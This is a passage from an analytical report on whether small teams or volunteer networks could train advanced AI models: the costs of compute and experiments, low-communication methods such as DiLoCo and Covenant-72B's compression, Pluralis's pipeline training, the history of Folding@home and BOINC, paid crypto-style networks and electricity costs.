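The 10²⁴ FLOP covers only a child's growing up, not the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that had already shaped the brain. Some people regard a newborn's brain as something like a model already trained on millions of lifetimes. If a developer had to repeat just one million lifetimes at 10²⁴ FLOP each, the total would be 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times as much as Grok 4's training used.

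Byrnes rejects this view because the instructions for building a brain have to fit into a fairly small genome. He also points to the chimpanzees, as Yudkowsky does. He accepts that evolution tuned the brain's structure and the settings of its learning method, but thinks a small team could find good values by trial and error. He may be right that the instructions evolution found are short, but finding them could still take a very long search, and we can't work out how long from the size of the genome. Developers do have one advantage over evolution, since they can study a finished brain.

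Commenters on Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1* also disagreed about whether the brain's method would arrive all at once. One argued that evolution works by small steps, each useful by itself, so the method must be a collection of many improvements, and AI researchers could expect partial successes on the way. Another replied that engineers also developed the steam engine step by step, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may find that it doesn't run until the last piece is in.

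Ryan, a critic in the discussion, expects the first version of any new method to be crude, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime to match top experts. If a lifetime takes 10²⁴ FLOP, that is 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4, and would cost well over a billion dollars at $2 a chip-hour. He therefore expects somebody with a very large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence. On this view, the method would first succeed in a data centre, even if it eventually fits in a basement.

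Byrnes replied that a half-finished version would do nothing impressive that language models can't already do. Once it did, he thinks, superintelligence would be at most 30 person-years of work away. If so, a large developer would have little reason to give the crude version a billion dollars' worth of chips, and the small group working on it could finish first. Ryan pointed out that chess and Go programs took many years to go from playing like ordinary players to beating the best. Byrnes thought those early programs were more like today's language models, and that his new method would be more like AlphaZero. No half-finished version exists, so neither of them can settle the matter by testing one.

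### The experiments before the final run

The $1.4 million pays for one successful run by people who already know what to do. Real developers spend most of their computing budgets on finding out. Epoch AI estimated what OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2024, mainly from press reports of documents the company had shown to investors:

| Use of the computing | Spending in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion |
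| Experiments, data generation, unreleased models and other research | about $4.5 billion |
| Answering users' questions | $1.8 billion |

Final runs therefore accounted for about 10% of the $5 billion spent on research and development. The most expensive was probably GPT-4.5's, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for three to five and a half months. Epoch AI also had to guess part of the total. The reports listed research computing at $1 billion after OpenAI had spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI took this to mean two years, which implies $2 billion of actual spending. The investor documents also included a forecast for the last quarter. Errors in these figures could change the share somewhat, but they would have to be very large to make final runs the main expense.

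Two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026 had similar proportions. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million research computing budget and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and machines sit idle between jobs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending.

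If a brain-like AI had the same ratio of other work to final run as OpenAI's models, the $1.4 million run would need about $13 million of other work. A well-funded small team could pay that. But OpenAI was mostly improving a method that it knew would work. A team looking for an entirely new one might need a hundred or a thousand attempts for each success, though it could make many of them on small models. Its chances depend mainly on whether a good idea shows its value at small scale. If each informative test costs $30,000, a team with $10 million can run more than 300 of them, but if each has to be as long as the final run, it can afford seven.

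OpenAI could pay for thousands of tests of brain-like methods with a tiny fraction of its computing budget, if it thought them worth trying. Its spending on research computing was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. For 2026 it committed to about $50 billion of computing for all purposes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

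### How quickly a fixed ability gets cheaper

Costs also fall over time. The commenter who priced a human lifetime of computing at $200,000 expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later, a drop of about a third each year. Researchers reduce the cost further by finding methods that reach the same result with fewer operations.

Estimates of the second kind of progress differ. OpenAI measured a 44-fold improvement in image recognition over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, according to a popular account, a long series of improvements has cut the necessary computing by many factors of ten. In a note added to his essay in July 2026, Byrnes called this account somewhat misleading. He thinks that, to the extent that it is true, the gains came from language models' dependence on data and computing and would not carry over to a brain-like method. Ryan observed that nobody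 outside the companies knows very well how much methods have improved since GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, because the details are largely secret.

The disagreement over how fast training methods become more efficient makes a large difference to forecasts. Suppose someone wanted to reproduce Grok 4's abilities with 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁶. Methods would take nearly twelve years to improve that much if efficiency grew 1.7-fold a year, but less than three years if it grew tenfold a year.

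Home users have not had to wait long to run good models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models on several tests of knowledge and reasoning and in users' ratings. But developers compete on these tests, and a small model may do better on them than at long, unfamiliar work. Home users also depend on others to pay for the training and the experiments that precede it.

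Most of this progress therefore helps followers. They can read what the leaders publish, hear rumours about the rest, study how the leaders' models behave and train on their answers. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this last purpose. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough, as it was for Leela's volunteers after AlphaZero. Denain and Wu expected followers to need fewer experiments and so to spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs. MiniMax's figures fit that expectation but Z.ai's don't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

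Whoever builds the first AGI will have no existing one to copy. If a large laboratory succeeds and its lead lasts a year, people may run something similar on their own graphics cards the following year, but the laboratory will still have been first. Cheaper computing could make a small team first only if the team has its own idea to test. If the commenter's forecast is right, by about 2030 such a team could run 30 experiments, each using a human lifetime's worth of computing, for less than $1 million.

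## Whether a model can be trained over home internet connections

A project that can't raise $1 million would have to run such experiments on computers that people already own. In raw speed, a thousand RTX 4090 gaming cards equal about 84 H100s. But neighbouring machines in a data centre can exchange tens of gigabytes a second, while a typical home connection uploads 7.5 megabytes (60 megabits) a second. Volunteers can train a model together only if their training methods make up for connections that are several thousand times slower.

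### What the machines have to exchange

In one step of training, a computer runs a batch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the words that actually came next, and calculates a small correction for every parameter. This list of corrections, called an update, is as long as the model. Under data parallelism, each computer processes different text, then they average their updates and all make the same change. Without averaging, they would soon have different models that nobody could usefully combine.

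SETI@home's program ran for about two hours and then sent back at most 30 detections. A node training the 7-billion-parameter model from the start of this report would have to send 28 gigabytes and receive another 28 after every step. At 60 megabits a second, the two transfers would take about two hours in total.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) does the same calculation for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters:

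1. At 32 bits per parameter, one update is about 21 trillion bits. Each node has to send its own update and receive the average, which doubles the traffic.
2. At 60 megabits a second, this takes about 8 days.
3. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, so it needed about 235,000 updates. At 8 days each, they would take about 5,000 years.

Most homes can download faster than they can upload, which might halve the total. But the total includes only the time spent on communication, not on the calculations.

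Memory is also a problem. At 16 bits per parameter, the finished model takes up about 1.3 terabytes, the combined memory of 56 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. Training needs several times more, because the computer also has to store the update and running averages for each parameter. Even with infinitely fast connections, volunteers couldn't train this model by data parallelism, because none of them could hold a full copy.

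### Exchanging updates less often

Most of the recent progress on communication builds on DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works like this:

1. Every node starts with the same copy of the model and gets its own share of the text.
2. Each node trains alone for many steps, changing only its own copy. These are the inner steps, and there can be up to 500 of them.
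3. Each node then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result combines the changes from all the inner steps, but it is no bigger than a single ordinary update.
4. The nodes average these differences and use the average to change the shared model. This is the outer step. Every node takes the new model and starts again.

With 500 inner steps, the nodes communicate 1/500 as often, which cuts the 5,000 years to about ten. According to Epoch AI, the resulting model is only slightly worse.

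Training becomes less efficient as more nodes join. The nodes' copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and averaging changes made to different copies is less useful than averaging changes made to the same one. In tests, going from one node to eight had the same effect on quality as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase adds another factor of 1.5, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computing as a data centre to reach the same quality. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and the real loss of efficiency could be larger or smaller.

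DiLoCo also depends on the exchanges succeeding, because they bring the copies back into agreement. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) warns that training can become unstable if exchanges fail, and proposes a version in which the nodes only have to agree approximately. This would help volunteers, whose laptops may go to sleep during an exchange.

Another version, Decoupled DiLoCo, lets the other nodes keep training when one fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test in which a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four regions of the United States matched the quality of one trained in a single data centre. The regions were connected at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, at least 33 times as fast as a typical home upload speed.

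Every node in these versions still needs enough memory to hold a full copy of the model, so a node in a large DiLoCo run is usually a server with eight data-centre chips.

### Sending smaller updates

Nodes can also round the numbers they send. Using 8 bits per number instead of 32 cuts the traffic to a quarter, and using 4 bits cuts it to an eighth.

Computers training a model together can further reduce the data they exchange by sending only the largest changes to the model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that the company Covenant AI trained over the internet in this way. Each node divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using two bits for the size of each number and 12 bits for its position. A block therefore took 896 bits instead of 131,072, which made the update about 146 times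 smaller.

Unless nodes make up for these omissions, a parameter that needs many small changes might never get any of them. The usual solution is error feedback, in which each node keeps what it didn't send and adds it to the next update. Suppose a parameter needs a change of 0.3 in every round, but a node sends only changes above 1. The leftovers grow to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and in the fourth round the node sends 1.2. The shared model gets the change three rounds late and in rounded form.

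Covenant's nodes also trained alone for 30 inner steps between exchanges. Together, the two methods reduced the traffic about 4,400-fold, which would cut DeepSeek-V3's 5,000 years to a little over one. But at most 20 nodes contributed at a time, and each downloaded the others' updates separately. If 10,000 nodes did this, each would have to download the equivalent of 68 full-sized updates per round, and the saving over ordinary data parallelism would disappear. To avoid this, somebody would have to run servers that added up the updates before the nodes downloaded them.

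Nodes can also keep training while they communicate, as in Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version in which they exchange one part of the model at a time. Together with infrequent exchanges and four-bit numbers, this reduced the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold. However, the average is slightly out of date when it arrives. A node that replaced its parameters with the average would lose the training it had done while waiting, so some systems instead add the difference between the average and the node's earlier parameters to its current ones.

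Epoch AI estimates that using four-bit numbers and partial updates would have let INTELLECT-1, an internet-trained model with 10 billion parameters, be eight times as large on the same connections. Sending data while the calculations are still running could double that again. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth will not limit such training any time soon. However, nobody has tested all the methods together at a large scale, and each makes the result a little worse.

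### Splitting the model between machines

Pipeline parallelism is the main way around the memory limit. A language model consists of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. In a pipeline, each node holds only a few consecutive layers, called a stage, so the model can be much larger than any home computer's memory. Each node processes the intermediate results from the previous stage and passes its own results on. After the last stage, the corrections travel back through the pipeline.

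The nodes communicate far more often, because intermediate results have to cross the internet from each stage to the next. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model that the company Pluralis Research trained with outside contributors. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, the model produces 5,120 numbers per token at each boundary between stages, or 671 million bits for the whole passage. Sending them at 200 megabits a second takes over three seconds, while a typical contributor's machine needed less than 0.3 seconds for its calculation, so the machine would have been idle more than nine tenths of the time.

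Pluralis avoided this problem by restricting the model's layers so that the receiving node can reconstruct all 5,120 numbers per token exactly from about 51. The nodes send only that smaller set, which makes each transfer about a hundred times smaller, so at the same speed it takes about 0.03 seconds. The restriction leaves the model less freedom to learn, and the same design without it would have about 12 billion parameters. In a test with a model of about 1 billion parameters, the loss was nearly the same as in a centralised run over roughly 10,000 steps.

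Pipelines become easier to run as the layers get wider. If each layer handles twice as many numbers per token, the nodes send twice as much data but do about four times as much arithmetic, so the bandwidth they need per unit of computing falls by about half. With data parallelism, a bigger model instead makes each exchange take longer.

Once a connection has enough bandwidth, latency, the delay before a message arrives, matters more. In the Pluralis run, contributors with the shortest delays processed an average of 98 batches a minute and those with the longest processed 58, although some of the difference came from their graphics cards. Bandwidth above the required 200 megabits a second made no difference.

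More machines can help by holding copies of the same stage, but the copies have to be kept similar. Pluralis averaged 5% of each stage's parameters every 20 steps, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps, and the copies drifted apart in between. Avraham and colleagues decided not to add machines to the slowest stage because the harm from extra drift would have outweighed the gain in speed. A larger crowd of volunteers would therefore not necessarily make training faster, even with good connections.

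### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning suits volunteers' connections better. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often use reinforcement learning to train it further on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. The attempts are independent, so volunteers' computers can produce them while a central group of machines does the training, as with Leela's chess games.

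The volunteers' copies of the model can be slightly out of date. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they are often two to five training steps behind, so the computers can keep working while a new copy downloads. The attempts the computers send back are text, which takes up very little bandwidth.

Downloading the model is the slow part. A 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter is 64 gigabytes, which takes about 85 minutes over a home connection of 100 megabits a second. Each training step would have to last at least 17 minutes for the copy to be at most five steps behind when it arrives. The trainers also have to run the old attempts through the current model before learning from them, which takes some extra computing.

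Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, used this method for INTELLECT-2 in 2025, with more than 800 nodes taking part. The system threw away any group of attempts that all did equally well, since the model can't learn from such a group which attempts to prefer. The nodes therefore had to produce more attempts, and together they used four times as much computing power as the machines that did the training.

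But INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a capable model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained. The project showed that many scattered machines can help improve an existing model, which is a smaller achievement than training one from scratch. The model is also 64 gigabytes, too large for a single gaming card, so a volunteer would need several cards or a compressed copy.

### Runs on data-centre machines

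In 2021 volunteers using a method called DeDLOC completed a training run in 22 days on consumer hardware. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), the same run would have taken more than three months on a standard server with eight V100s, an older data-centre chip. The organisers had to approve each participant, and the model had to be small because every node held a complete copy of it.

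Later projects trained much larger models, mostly on much larger machines. INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect finished in 2024, used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and eight-bit updates. It ran on up to 14 approved nodes with eight H100s each. Each node trained alone for about 38 minutes, then spent around eight minutes exchanging updates, so the nodes were training 82% of the time.

Covenant AI let anyone join who had at least eight B200s, which are newer data-centre chips than the H100. An average of 17 nodes contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the run. The participants were operators of expensive servers, not hobbyists, and they earned rewards through Bittensor, the network on which AI systems rate each other.

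Because Covenant let strangers take part, it had to check their work. SETI@home could give the same work unit to two computers and compare the answers, but doing all the training twice would have doubled the computation. Covenant instead ran a small amount of text through the model with and without a node's update to see whether the update improved the predictions. It also checked whether the improvement was greater on the text assigned to that node than on other text. If it wasn't, the node might have copied another node's work. On average, 24 nodes submitted updates in each round, and about 30% of the submissions went unused, partly because Covenant kept spare nodes ready to replace any that dropped out.

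Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B and two earlier internet-trained models against three from data centres. The tests included MMLU, the exam questions used for Chinchilla, HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Trained | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
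| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | over the internet | 32.7% | 70.3% | 44.8% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | over the internet | 24.2% | 63.7% | 31.1% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | over the internet | 67.1% | 80.6% | 56.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | in a data centre | 41.7% | 76.2% | 45.1% |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | in a data centre | 65.5% | 82.9% | 53.8% |
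| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | in a data centre | 65.6% | 84.3% | 57.4% |

INTELLECT-1 did worse than the smaller LLaMA-2-7B on all three tests, though LLaMA-2-7B had trained on twice as much text. Consilience, from Nous Research, did no better on MMLU than random guessing, which gets a quarter of the four-option questions right. Covenant-72B did much better than both. It matched or slightly beat the larger data-centre models on MMLU but did worse than them on HellaSwag.

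The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet, because the models learned from different text. Covenant's last 14 billion tokens were higher-quality text, including examples of following instructions, and training on them improved its results on the harder tests. The data-centre models were also old by 2026. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and the best models had improved greatly since then. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

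Lidin and colleagues report that the nodes computed for 20 minutes at a time and then communicated for only 70 seconds, with uploads limited to 110 megabits a second and downloads to 500. These figures are hard to reconcile with the size of the updates. Even with 146-fold compression, each update is about 2 gigabytes, so uploading one would take over two minutes and downloading those of 20 nodes would take more than ten. The 70 seconds would make sense if the limits were in megabytes a second, which is eight times as fast. At the stated speeds, the nodes would have been idle for over a third of the time.

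0G Labs (2026), a company that sells services for decentralised AI, claims an even larger run. It said in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over connections of 1 gigabit a second, using technology developed with China Mobile. It has since started training the model again and promised to publish the result. Until outsiders can test the claim, it is weaker evidence than Covenant's results.

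### Runs on consumer graphics cards

Pluralis has come closest to training a large model on the kind of equipment people have at home. After training an 8-billion-parameter model across scattered machines, it ran a public project in 2025 to train one with 7.5 billion parameters on a volunteer network. The copies of each stage of the model had to exchange compressed updates before every step. Waiting for these exchanges became the main obstacle, so Pluralis switched to averaging in the background for its next run.

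That run, Pluralis-8B, lasted 40 days in May and June 2026 and covered 500 billion tokens. The company excluded the most powerful data-centre chips to show that it could train the model without them. Over the run, 330 contributor nodes took part, about 60 at a time. Pluralis counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures, including machines that left and came back. Around step 40,000, many nodes left at once. The loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening.

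For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. The network's final loss was 2.41. Pluralis compared its progress with a centralised run, which did slightly better, but stopped that run after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Both runs used the same restricted model and partial averaging, so the comparison measures the harm done by unreliable machines but not any done by the compression.

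It is much less clear how many of the machines were in homes. The RTX 4090 and 5090, both gaming cards, made up 55% of the nodes over the whole run. By late June they were only about 40% of those connected, and the most common card was the L40S, a data-centre model. Half of the machines had at least 504 gigabytes of main memory, far more than an ordinary home PC has, which suggests that many were servers. Avraham and colleagues thank 176 operators, many of whom they don't know personally, but don't say how many owned their machines rather than renting them.

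The contributors also depended on Pluralis's own machines. Pluralis alone ran the first and last of the seven stages, and those two had about 30% of the network's computing power. It kept four more machines in each of the five middle stages, where the contributors worked. Only Pluralis's machines did the averaging. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised, though they hope that later ones will be.

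An ordinary home connection might not have been good enough. The rules required 200 megabits a second for downloads and a delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Pluralis estimated that in the worst case a contributor would have to send and receive at least 113 megabits a second, nearly twice the typical home upload speed. In simulations at 50 and 100 megabits, the averaging failed more often. Partial failures did little harm, but in a separate experiment the model learned noticeably more slowly when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed the averaging.

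Many volunteers also lend their computers for only part of the day. SETI@home could use whatever a computer finished before its owner came back. In the Pluralis run, a new contributor's copy of its stage was usually out of date by the time the download finished. The contributor then spent 400 steps receiving averages and another 100 processing text before its work counted towards the model, which took about seven hours at about 50 seconds a step. Someone who lent a gaming PC for eight hours every night would have contributed about one hour of useful work each night.

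A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need a much longer pipeline. The middle stages of Pluralis-8B hold just under a billion parameters each, so 671 billion parameters would take more than 700 stages of that size. Each batch returns to its coordinating program between stages, so it would make about a hundred times as many trips over the internet as with seven stages. Wider layers would mean more computation per trip. Graphics cards with more memory could hold bigger stages, but fewer people have them at home.

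## Whether volunteers can gather enough computing power

Even if engineers solved these communication problems and a network of home computers could train a model as well as a data centre of the same total speed, a project would still need enough people to join. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, is the best guide to how many might.

### Folding@home's peak

Folding@home simulates how proteins move, which helps researchers look for drugs. Its scientists split each problem into short simulations that run independently, much like SETI@home's work units. In early 2020 the project had about 30,000 active devices. After it switched to studying the virus that causes COVID-19, it grew to over a million in less than three months. In *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (2021), Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues say that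 many people felt helpless and liked having something they could do.

Figures that a volunteer copied into *F@H OS Stats*, a thread on the project's forum, show that the number of processors rose from about 111,000 to 387,000 in March. The number of cores, the parts of a processor that calculate independently, rose ninefold. The added processors averaged nearly ten cores each, compared with three for the earlier ones, so they were probably newer PCs or servers. Technology organisations took part as well as individuals.

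Epoch AI puts the project's peak speed at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Zimmerman and colleagues estimate only 1.01 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They counted the machines that took part within three days, about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores, and assumed every card was slower than one sold in 2014. The project's website uses a longer period, which can include machines that were never running at the same time.

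The table shows how long the two best-known training runs would take at these speeds, if every machine worked perfectly and nobody left. The last row uses Folding@home's speed at the end of October 2025.

| Speed of the network | GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (highest figure for 2020) | 95 days | 6.5 years |
| 1.01 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (cautious figure for 2020) | 229 days | 16 years |
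| 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (October 2025) | 26 years | 640 years |

On paper, Folding@home at its height could therefore have trained GPT-4 in about three months. But chips run well below their peak speed in real training. OpenAI's chips averaged only 32 to 36% of peak when training GPT-4, according to *GPT@home*, an article by Gensyn, a company building a network for training AI on other people's machines. At 35% of peak, the volunteers' computers would have needed about nine months to train GPT-4 and over 18 years to train Grok 4.

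Folding@home also counts about twice as many operations for a graphics card as the card performs, because an ordinary processor would need more operations to do the same work. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that the project's speed doesn't translate directly to AI, which involves very different calculations.

A modern project could reach the same speed with far fewer people, since about 29,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards have a combined peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. But the companies also have better chips now, and they buy hundreds of thousands of them.

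### How long volunteers stay

The number of active Folding@home users began to fall soon after the peak. By October 2025 the project was running at about 1% of its highest speed. In another thread on the forum, *Historical TFLOPS stats*, the original poster expected some people to lose interest after the pandemic but was surprised to find activity below even its 2018 level.

Other projects shrank as well. BOINC had about 700,000 active devices when Anderson described it in 2019. By November 2023 it had 39,600 volunteers with just over 132,000 computers, according to the astronomy blog Astrobites. Part of the fall came when SETI@home stopped sending out work in March 2020.

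The number of computers in the world does not limit volunteer computing. Anderson (2022), in *A brief history of BOINC*, guessed that volunteers could in principle lend 10 billion processors and almost as many graphics chips. He had hoped that thousands of scientists would use them, but the BOINC projects got far less publicity than SETI@home had in its first year. Anderson asked the National Science Foundation, which funded BOINC, to advertise it. The agency's publicity staff were interested at first, but he believes that somebody senior vetoed the idea.

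Volunteers can also leave over small inconveniences. When SETI@home moved to BOINC, many people disliked the more complicated program, and the number of volunteers fell from about 600,000 to 300,000. A training project that changed its software halfway through a run could lose half its computing power.

An AGI project would have to give volunteers as good a reason to join as Folding@home does. Many of Folding@home's regular volunteers have friends or relatives with the diseases it studies. Some people would donate computing power to prevent a single company from controlling AGI, but others think AGI is dangerous and would prefer that nobody build it. The project would also have to keep people interested for months without a pandemic to keep it in the news.

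### Whether the gap is closing

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computing power as those of the frontier developers. The internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020. Epoch AI put their growth at about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold a year for the frontier runs.

If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year. Epoch AI calculated that the internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. A gap of exactly 1,000-fold would close in about five years, since 4⁵ is 1,024, so the difference may be only rounding. The growth rate is a bigger source of error. A 600,000-fold increase takes 4.4 years at 20-fold a year. If the increase took five years, the rate was about 14-fold a year, and the gap would take about six and a half years to close.

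All these dates assume that the networks can keep finding more machines. Epoch AI estimated how many they might find by looking at Folding@home and the equipment used to mine Bitcoin. It concluded that today's networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, and that if they also trained for longer, they could do runs 50 to 5,000 times the present size. It said the current growth could therefore last three to six years.

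Three to six years is too long for the stated growth rate. At 20-fold a year, runs become 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8 years. Reaching those sizes would take three to six years only if growth slowed to about fourfold a year. The internet runs would then grow more slowly than the frontier and fall further behind.

The frontier also keeps moving while the networks use up their room to grow:

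| Room for growth | Time at 20-fold a year | Frontier's growth in that time | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 1.3 years | about 8-fold | about 160-fold |
| 5,000-fold | 2.8 years | nearly 100-fold | about 20-fold |

So even a network on Bitcoin's scale would run out of machines while its training runs were still about 20 times too small to match the frontier. This supports Epoch AI's conclusion that internet-distributed training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The networks could catch up if frontier developers slowed down, for instance because investors stopped paying for larger data centres.

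The latest runs don't show 20-fold annual growth. Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI described in 2026, took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI had already estimated the largest earlier runs at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³. Pluralis-8B, which finished in June 2026, took only about 2.6 × 10²² by the usual rule of thumb, though its purpose was to show that smaller machines could do the work. 0G Labs may have done a larger run, but outsiders haven't confirmed it. These are too few runs to establish that growth has slowed, but a forecast that depends on 20-fold growth every year will hold only if someone completes a much larger run soon.

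Prime Intellect specialises in distributed training and trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, but it used a single centralised cluster for the larger INTELLECT-3. Epoch AI thinks the techniques would carry over to a scattered network.

Epoch AI also estimated that the largest active network it could find, Covenant AI's, runs at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s after allowing for waste. That is about 1/300 of the speed of a leading data centre, and training Grok 4 at that speed would take nearly 18 years. The estimate may be too high for the Covenant-72B run, which used an average of 17 nodes with eight B200s each. Together, those nodes had a peak speed of only about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in the usual 16-bit arithmetic.

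### Paying for the machines

Gensyn argues that donated projects stay small because volunteers bear all the costs. It proposes paying contributors in the network's own digital currency, as Bitcoin does. People who join early get larger rewards, and the currency may rise in value if the network grows.

Bitcoin miners are machines that guess numbers to find one that meets a certain condition, and the owner of the first machine to find it receives new coins. Together they make about 943 billion billion guesses a second. One mining company estimated that the equipment cost $30 million for each billion billion guesses a second. The total is therefore about $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, which could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the size of Grok 4's.

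Bitcoin's existing machines can't supply the computing power for artificial general intelligence, because their chips can only compute the guesses used in mining. But they show how much equipment people will buy if the rewards are good enough.

Alexander Long of Pluralis, which also builds distributed training systems, concludes in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) that a network that pays its contributors could become far larger than any company's. He accepts that volunteers have never come close to the large companies. By his estimate, Folding@home at its 2020 peak had about a hundredth of the computing power of the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024. But Bitcoin's miners, who are paid, used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times as much electricity as Meta's chips would use.

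His comparison is less favourable now that data centres have grown. Bitcoin's 17 gigawatts is only about 18 times the power capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI site in September 2026. Electricity is also a misleading measure, because mining machines are cheap for the amount of power they use. Bitcoin's equipment cost less than $2 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch AI's design for a very large training run came to about $24 billion per gigawatt. Rewards big enough to pay for 17 gigawatts of mining machines would pay for little more than one gigawatt of AI chips.

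Ethereum, another digital currency, is a closer precedent for home computers because its miners used graphics cards. Gensyn says that at Ethereum's peak, miners ran several million cards and used electricity at a rate of 70 terawatt-hours a year. Ethereum stopped rewarding this work in September 2022, which left owners with many spare cards. Folding@home's output rose that month and then fell early the next year. Some former miners may have donated computing time on their cards and then stopped, but nobody has established that.

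Rewards also attract people who run machines as a business. Anyone who can make money from one machine has a reason to buy a thousand and put them where electricity is cheap, as professional Bitcoin miners do. Covenant AI's contributors also needed servers that hardly any household owns. A paid network could therefore become very large while the share of its computing done in people's homes became very small.

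There are plenty of AI chips for such a network to rent. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, with less than 2% in the largest data centre. If a network could use 1% of them at 40% of their peak speed, it could match the computation used to train Grok 4 in about three months. Companies own most of these chips, though, and can rent idle ones to anyone.

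Somebody also has to provide the money. Bitcoin can pay its miners because people buy the coins. Gensyn admits that a network can easily reward people for providing computers that nobody wants to use. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the best-known start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million from investors by 2025. A training run the size of Grok 4's would cost nearly $700 million, assuming each H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak performance.

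Long expects a network to grow in stages. Critics object that nobody will join until the network can train a large model, and that it can't train one until enough people have joined. Long replies that a small network can first adapt existing models to narrow jobs, such as generating a particular kind of image or cloning voices, and use the same software as it grows. This is a reasonable way to start a business, but companies with their own data centres can sell the same services.

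### Electricity

Volunteers who lend a project their computers still pay for the electricity. Repeating Grok 4's training in 100 days would take 1.7 million RTX 4090s running day and night, assuming they achieved 40% of peak speed. At 450 watts, each card would use 1,080 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $160 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If people lent their machines for only eight hours a night, the project would need over five million cards.

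Many enthusiasts could afford $160, and some would pay more for a hobby. But the total is about $280 million, or 40% of the cost of renting H100s for the whole job. At the speeds used here, an H100 does nearly eight times as much arithmetic as an RTX 4090 for the same electricity. If the volunteers' training also needed six times as much computing, as Epoch AI's rough extrapolation for 10,000 DiLoCo nodes suggests, their electricity would cost $1.7 billion. It would then be much cheaper for them to pay for the project to rent a data centre.

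Long makes several replies about cost:

- Scattered machines don't need the cooling systems that he says account for about 40% of a data centre's running costs.
- Their owners can use small, cheap sources of power, such as gas from landfill sites, or surplus electricity that would otherwise go to waste.
- It matters less if a machine spends much of its time waiting, because the owner bought it for something else.

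The first and third replies apply to an ordinary home, but the second mostly helps someone who can put a shed full of graphics cards next to a landfill. Long also thinks quality matters more than price, since a network that trained the best model would attract enough users to justify the expense. That would be true only if the network became larger than the companies' data centres, which is the point in dispute.

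### Cheating

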